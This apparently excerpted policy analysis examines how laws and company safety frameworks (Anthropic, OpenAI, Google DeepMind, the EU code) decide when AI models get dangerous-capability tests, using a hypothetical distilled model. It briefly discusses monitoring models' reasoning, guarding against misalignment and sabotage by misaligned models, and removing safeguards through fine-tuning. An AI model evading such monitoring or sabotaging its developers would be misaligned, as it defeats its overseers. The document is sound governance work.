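A law could also regulate companies instead of models. It could require any company that has spent $1 billion on AI development to test every model it releases, whatever its size. This would cover S if a large company had built it. It would also remove the incentive to keep a model just under a compute threshold, and it could apply to models that a company uses only internally.

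The American laws use company size much more narrowly, to decide which developers of frontier models have extra duties. Extending those duties to a large developer's smaller models would be a modest change. These companies already have staff who run such tests, and the added cost would be small compared with what they spend on training.

Rules that cover only large companies can miss capable models, because small companies can build them, especially by starting from someone else's model. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on the post-training that turned V3's base into R1. A company that did the same to an open-weight model might stay far below a spending threshold, and under the most natural reading of the state laws, it wouldn't count as a frontier developer. New York's definition, for example, requires the person training the model to have used, or to intend to use, enough compute to meet the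 threshold. Rules for large companies should therefore supplement rules about models rather than replace them.

### A separate limit on post-training

A law could count post-training on its own, so that the large pre-training total doesn't hide it. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes such a limit in a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Ruiloba Portilla lists three thresholds:

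- Above 10^22 FLOP, a training run would need declaration, approval and oversight.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the agreement would prohibit a post-training run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it would prohibit any training run.

The ban is ten times stricter than Europe's threshold for extra scrutiny. Barnett, who works at MIRI, says its researchers want to stop dangerous models before they exist because controlling them afterwards would mean monitoring even small groups of chips. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and countries can't easily prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. It makes sense to accept many more false alarms if missing even one dangerous model can't be undone.

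S would break both prohibitions. Its reinforcement learning and fine-tuning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit on post-training. The same limit would have allowed R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which took an estimated 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP and is the best-documented case of post-training making a model much more capable. Nobody could train a new V3 under the agreement, but a developer who already had V3 could repeat that reinforcement learning without breaking the ban, though probably only with approval.

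Distillation would be even easier. Training S for three passes through a dataset the size of R1's takes about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the amount that requires a declaration. A post-training limit low enough to stop this would also cover much routine fine-tuning.

If a law only requires tests, the compute threshold matters less. The law could require developers to retest a model after any new round of reasoning training or any distillation from a stronger model, with a compute limit as a backstop for other large training runs. The first two triggers would catch both R1-Zero and its student models because they depend on the kind of training rather than the amount.

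MIRI's proposal also includes measures to keep its thresholds from becoming outdated. As Barnett describes it, countries would restrict research that made training more efficient and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. This fits the aim of a halt, since a ban with a fixed threshold would otherwise weaken every year. But governments would have to control research as well as products, and Barnett acknowledges that enforcing this across borders may be difficult. A country that only wants to require reports and tests can lower its threshold instead.

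### Declaring and testing inference budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes that the law also regulate how much computation a model uses at run time. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model. They would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and for high-risk uses they would keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors. Signed technical specifications and access logs would let an outsider check the declaration. The requirements could become annexes to the EU's Code of Practice, and Caparelli Piochi argues none of them depends on a research breakthrough.

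This would fix a weakness in current rules, but it would limit only each call, not the whole task. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may call a model hundreds of times. If S's provider declared a maximum of 50,000 tokens per call, an agent making 300 calls could use 15 million tokens, enough to cross the danger line in the earlier example. Developers should declare and test a budget for each task, including repeated attempts if the service allows them.

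The proposal works best for models that a company runs on its own machines. For an open-weight model, Caparelli Piochi suggests publishing the information in the model's documentation instead. Users would then know what the developer had tested, but anyone could still use more compute, so the test should use the largest budget a serious misuser could afford. As Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, distillation also needs a separate rule requiring developers to disclose which models they distilled theirs from.

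### Controls on running models

Regulators could also place duties on the companies that run models for others. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, using the documentation of four large providers:

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology already in use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, limiting usage, filtering answers, cutting off access |
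| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Using secure hardware to confirm which model ran |
| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The top rating, which fifteen of the twenty mechanisms received, means only that a large provider already uses the underlying technology. A regulator might still be unable to rely on the mechanism. Companies count tokens to bill customers, for example, but a regulator would need a way to check that they reported the counts honestly. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings also involve some judgment. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave the same rating to five.

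Most of these controls don't apply to open-weight models because providers enforce them through their service. A provider can identify its customers, limit their tokens and close their accounts. If someone downloads S and runs it at home, the provider can't count the tokens and has no account to close. Safeguards trained into the model remain in the downloaded copy, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning.

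Reporting capability test results is the clearest exception, since the developer can do it before release. The timing of the trigger is especially important for an open-weight model, because a regulator that learns about a danger a month after release can warn potential victims but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### A trigger that would cover S

A law could combine the better parts of these approaches by requiring tests before release if a model meets any one of three conditions:

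1. Its training compute, including post-training, exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a number that officials can move in either direction.
2. Its developer trained it on more than a billion tokens written by a model that meets condition 1 or condition 3.
3. It scores close to a model above the threshold on a short screening test for a dangerous skill, at a token budget that the regulator sets.

GPT-4o would meet condition 1. S would meet condition 2, because its teacher was trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and generated 100 billion tokens for it. R1 would probably have met condition 3, because it matched o1 in mathematics and came close in science, though a screening test for a dangerous skill might have given a different result. The models distilled from R1 were trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, so they would be covered if R1 was.

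The billion-token minimum is a guess. It should exempt researchers who use a few thousand answers from a commercial model, but it could miss a smaller, better-chosen set of answers. Officials should therefore be able to change it as well. Condition 3 works only if somebody runs the screening test on models that meet neither of the other conditions. A government institute could do this for new open-weight models, using short runs to decide which ones need a full test.

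Small developers might not be able to pay for a full evaluation, so the law could let the same institute test their models for them.

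## Writing and maintaining triggers in a developer's safety framework

S's developer can set its own triggers before any law covers S by writing them into a safety framework, a public document describing when a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it does about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

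A framework needs a test trigger, which determines when the developer must run a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a safeguard trigger, which determines what the developer must do in response to the result, such as tighten security or delay a release. As with a legal duty to test, the test trigger has to be something the developer can check before running the evaluation, such as a date, a new training run or a new tool. The safeguard trigger should depend on the measured capability.

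### Anthropic's move away from fixed multiples

Under its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer between a model and a dangerous threshold, according to the changelog in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If a model just outside that buffer grew fourfold in effective compute before the next test, a factor of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 would be left to cover gains from tools, fine-tuning and longer reasoning. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to increasing compute more than fivefold, so a single one could have used up the remaining buffer.

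Anthropic lengthened the interval in October 2024. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if either of two things had happened since the last one:

- its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

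Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for how much such methods add. Time is a crude substitute, since six months might bring only minor fine-tuning or might bring the first reasoning models. Still, it was a useful backstop. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives the example of compute and algorithmic efficiency each growing threefold a year, or ninefold together. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven and a half months (log 4 ÷ log 9 = 0.63 years), so the six-month rule would usually have come due first.

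The company had trouble keeping to the original rules. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and extended the interval to avoid rushed work. Its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But the missing techniques are among the easiest ways to raise a model's score with more inference compute, so the tests missed some of the gains that the buffer was supposed to cover.

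Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the fourfold rule. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, the report covers every publicly deployed model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

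- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

This rule compares each new model with models that Anthropic has already analysed, so small improvements add up even if they arrive one at a time. But the policy doesn't quantify "significantly", and Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies. The conditions also apply to models rather than to changes in how people use them. If an existing model gained a much better scaffold or a larger token budget, Anthropic could wait until the next risk report to cover the change. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication,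 so a change made just after the date it describes might not appear in a report until about seven months later.

Anthropic says it will work toward regular public reviews of its reports by outside experts, who would see a nearly complete version of each report and comment on its reasoning and on what the company withheld. It has to commission such a review in only two cases: when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic expects that its safety argument about sabotage by misaligned models may at first rely heavily on the limits of the models' capabilities. That argument goes out of date when capabilities improve, so it needs a test trigger more than most.

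### What a dangerous result obliges Anthropic to do

Version 3.0 also weakened the safeguard trigger. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3. If it couldn't apply them and had no adequate interim measures, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete its parameters, depending on which protection was missing.

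Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include screening requests and answers, controlling who can get exemptions, and guarding against theft. For more advanced dangers, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become much more likely, but it doesn't promise to stop if it can't make that argument itself. It does commit to delaying development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and is about to build a model that can automate AI research.

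Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument deserves weight where safeguards are very burdensome, but it doesn't justify removing the fourfold rule, since a company can test its models without falling far behind. The better argument for removing the rule is that the methods were too immature to support precise numbers.

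A safeguard trigger can be hard to write even without a compute multiple. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was constant or slowing for other reasons. Whether a model triggers safeguards under this condition therefore depends partly on factors unrelated to the model, such as the supply of chips. The other condition, that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, is closer to a measure of capability.

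### OpenAI's deployment triggers

OpenAI also began with a multiple of effective compute. In 2023 it committed to evaluate frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). It also planned, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), to test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular misuse, to see the worst case it knew of.

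The testing scope in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains no multiple. It covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. The examples are:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
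- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing its parameters or adding major features;
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

This list is better than a compute multiple for catching models like S, and three of the four examples could apply without a large training run. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often with less training. It therefore relies on automated tests for every covered model and adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials, where it needs more evidence.

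The weak point is how OpenAI treats distilled models. It says that a model distilled from one below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This exemption is sensible for a student that only imitates its teacher, but S also went through reinforcement learning after distillation, and the teacher's test result may be out of date or come from a small token budget. The exemption should apply only if the teacher's test is recent and the student has had no other substantial training.

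For cybersecurity, the two levels in OpenAI's framework oblige it to do the following:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws | Protect the model from theft, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
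| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

In August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored the model's reasoning, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

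OpenAI acted quickly but did not announce a halt to development. That may be consistent with its framework, since failing to rule out that a model has reached a level is different from finding that it has. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out. A framework should specify in advance how to treat such models, as Anthropic's version 2.2 did, because uncertain results will be common near a threshold.

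The two OpenAI documents also cover different models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that California's law or the AI Act covers, so it depends on those laws' compute thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on those thresholds. If OpenAI built S, only the *Preparedness Framework* could require a test, unless European officials designated the model.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

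Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. Under version 3.1 (2026), the company runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, it runs a quicker check on various checkpoints after a post-training run ends. This check considers where the model came from, its size, what kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. The company then runs a full assessment if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

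Triggering the quick check at the end of post-training is a good choice, because post-training gives a model like R1 abilities that its compute total barely reflects. Size is still useful as one indicator among several. Google DeepMind may also run the check on models behind the frontier, but it doesn't have to.

The framework's most useful idea is the alert threshold, a score set below the dangerous level to warn the company that a model might reach that level before the next assessment. If faster progress makes the gap between the two too small, the company can test more often or move the alert threshold. It also tries to use suitable scaffolds and inference compute, so that the tests reflect the systems others will probably build with the model.

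When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level, the company may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the old threshold was wrong, but it also allows a company under commercial pressure to move the threshold after a model has crossed it. Publishing each change with the evidence behind it would help guard against this.

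If a model reaches the level at which misuse could cause severe harm, the company releases it only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable, based on a structured argument called a safety case. The company also recommends a level of security for the model's parameters. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

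None of the three companies would exempt S because of its size alone, but only one would definitely have to analyse it:

| If S belonged to | Would S need a test or analysis? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in the next risk report after its public release, possibly together with similar models |
| OpenAI | Yes, if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI had not addressed |
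| Google DeepMind | Perhaps, since checks on models behind the frontier are optional |

### Test points in the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to naming inference compute as a trigger. Its safety chapter requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life. Its examples of how to define these points include inference compute, affordances (the tools and access a model has), time, training compute and user access.

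Ansari's *Beyond Training* describes existing regimes as silent on inference. That is true of the thresholds that decide which models the law covers, but the Code mentions inference as a reason to test a covered model again. Its reasons are only examples, though, so a signatory could define its test points by time and training compute alone. The chapter also applies only to models in the systemic-risk category, so it wouldn't cover S unless the Commission designated S.

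OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework the company keeps under the Code. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. S's developer could do the same and make the conditions specific. For example, it could state that its conclusion holds for attempts of up to 50 million tokens with a named scaffold, and lapses when users can easily use more tokens or a better scaffold.

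### Working out a safety margin

An alert threshold needs a number. Take the imaginary curve from S's network-attack tests, on which S scored 30% with 50 million tokens and each doubling of the budget added 5.4 points. Suppose the developer's framework requires much stronger safeguards at 50%. S then has to gain 20 points:

20 ÷ 5.4 = 3.7 doublings, and 2^3.7 ≈ 13

S would reach the line with a budget 13 times larger if the curve kept rising at the same rate. If the budgets misusers can afford grew 13-fold in a year, S would reach the line in about that time, without anyone changing its parameters.

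In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But this estimate includes the effect of better models, which reach the same score with fewer or cheaper tokens. S's parameters stay the same, so running it gets cheaper only through cheaper chips and more efficient software. The 13-fold figure therefore overstates how fast S's affordable budget will grow.

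The table compares it with two slower rates. The threefold rate is a guess. The slowest rate assumes that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, as in the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, and that software for running models doesn't improve.

| Yearly growth in affordable budget | Time for S to reach 50% | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | 1 year | 10 points |
| 3 times | 2.3 years | 4.3 points |
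| 1.4 times | 7.4 years | 1.4 points |

However, these times assume that 50 million tokens is the most a misuser can afford today. At $0.20 per million tokens, an attempt of that size costs $10, and one with 650 million tokens costs $130. Many criminals could pay that now, so the developer may not have the year of warning. The developer should first test at the largest budget a serious misuser could afford today, then allow for growth in that budget. Running 71 tasks five times each at 650 million tokens per attempt would cost about $46,000, which is a lot for a university laboratory but little for a company that trained a model like S.

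A margin should also cover gains other than larger budgets:

alert threshold = safeguard line − growth in budgets − better tools and fine-tuning − measurement error

With six months between tests, the allowance for budgets is 10 points, from the cautious row of the table. A rough allowance for tools is 9.5 points, which is how much a better scaffold added to Claude Opus 4.5's score on a software benchmark, though this figure comes from a different model and test. Two standard errors on 355 runs add at least 5 points. The alert threshold would then be 50 − 10 − 9.5 − 5, or about 25%. S already scores 30%, so its developer should start preparing the stronger safeguards now.

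Anthropic abandoned its numerical buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Each number in this calculation is uncertain, but a developer without a numerical buffer still has to decide how close is too close, and outsiders can't see or challenge its assumption. A developer would do better to publish a rough margin with its reasoning and correct it after each round of tests. If S gained 12 points in six months instead of the expected 10, for example, the next margin should be wider.

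### Events that should prompt a new test

A margin is valid only while the assumptions behind it hold. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and reassesses its tests when techniques improve. S's developer could turn that principle into specific conditions. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Event | Condition for a new test | Closest existing provision |
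|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets | The service allows twice the tested number of tokens per task | The Code of Practice gives inference compute as an example of a test point |
| Cheaper inference | The cost of the tested budget has halved | Google DeepMind can adjust its alert thresholds when progress speeds up |
| New tools | The developer adds a major tool, or a public scaffold clearly beats the tested one | OpenAI's rule on significant new features |
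| New fine-tuning access | Before customers can train the model on their own data | OpenAI's rule on enabling fine-tuning |
| Release of weights | Before anyone can download the parameters | OpenAI's rule on releasing weights |

A developer should also test a model after changing its parameters, such as through further reinforcement learning or distillation. But all five events in the table can happen without a change to the parameters, so a developer that monitors only its own training runs would miss them.

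The first and last two events are the developer's own decisions, so it can test before they take effect. The others can happen without its involvement, so someone at the company has to track prices and public scaffolds. A calendar rule is still useful in case that person misses something. Six months seems reasonable for a model near an alert threshold, and a year for one far below it.

A retest doesn't always have to be a full one. When the price of inference halves, the developer can often read the new score off its existing curve of score against inference budget, if its earlier test went well beyond what was then affordable. A new scaffold requires fresh runs because it can change the shape of that curve. Fine-tuning access requires testing a copy of the model trained for the dangerous task. In each case, the developer can start with a short screening test and continue only if the score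 has moved by more than its measurement error.

The framework should name the person who decides whether an event has occurred and require a written reason when they decide it has not. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a trigger was never met or the developer forgot to check it. Anthropic already commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, and the reviewer could also read these decisions.

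### Settling the margin before releasing weights

If a new scaffold pushes S past the capability threshold while S is available only as a service, S's developer can still limit tokens, add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer cannot do this to downloaded copies, so the margin for an open-weight release has to cover the whole period in which the model could be dangerous, not just the few months until the next test.

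Suppose the developer chooses five years. At the slowest rate in the table, affordable budgets double 2.5 times in that period, which adds 13.5 points. With the same allowances for tools and measurement error, the alert threshold falls to about 22%. S scored 30%, so the developer shouldn't release its parameters on this evidence. At the threefold rate, budgets alone would add 43 points over five years, more than enough to take S past the line. The curve might flatten long before then, but the developer would have to show that by testing at much larger budgets before release.

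A developer also needs a larger margin if users can fine-tune the model. Anthropic noted in 2025 that a model might not be able to pass its misuse-resistance tests if the company released the parameters or let untrusted users fine-tune it without monitoring. OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access it expects to give. If it plans to release a model's parameters, it fine-tunes the model itself as part of the testing, as it did with gpt-oss. A developer that hasn't run such a test has no starting score from which to measure the margin.

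Google DeepMind allows an exception to its security recommendations if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's parameters outweigh the risks. It also considers what other public models can already do. This is fair, because S adds little danger if a stronger open-weight model with the same skills is already available. But the developer should compare the models on the dangerous tasks and publish the comparison before the release. Otherwise each company could justify its release by pointing to the last one, and the risk could rise step by step, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

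### Developers' objections about cost and delay

Developers have good reasons to resist constant testing. Anthropic found that testing every three months took teams' time away from running more comprehensive tests and developing better methods. Its 2025 policy allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment and the decision that followed. A company that changed its product every few weeks could not finish such an assessment before the next change.

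A developer can meet much of this objection by running a short automated test for each event and a full assessment only when the score changes. This would rarely delay a minor update by more than a few days, and running the models costs relatively little. Expert staff are scarcer, and biological tests that need a laboratory can take much longer, so a developer should schedule those tests around major releases and rely on the alert threshold between them.

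The harder objection is that delaying a release after a bad result may prevent little harm. If S's developer takes three months to build safeguards, a competitor may release a similar model without them. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards in that situation. It must first confirm that the other model exists and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Conditions like these are better than an unlimited right to match the least careful company, though OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

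Competition is a much weaker reason for not testing at all. S's developer can run the tests while it prepares the release and use the results to decide which safeguards are worth adding. Sharing the results would also help others, because a rival with a similar model will probably face the same danger within months.

Fixed numbers go out of date, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found with their compute multiples, so a developer can give each number an expiry date. If nobody has reviewed S's 50-million-token budget or its 25% alert threshold within six months, the framework could require the developer to treat S as having reached the threshold until somebody does.
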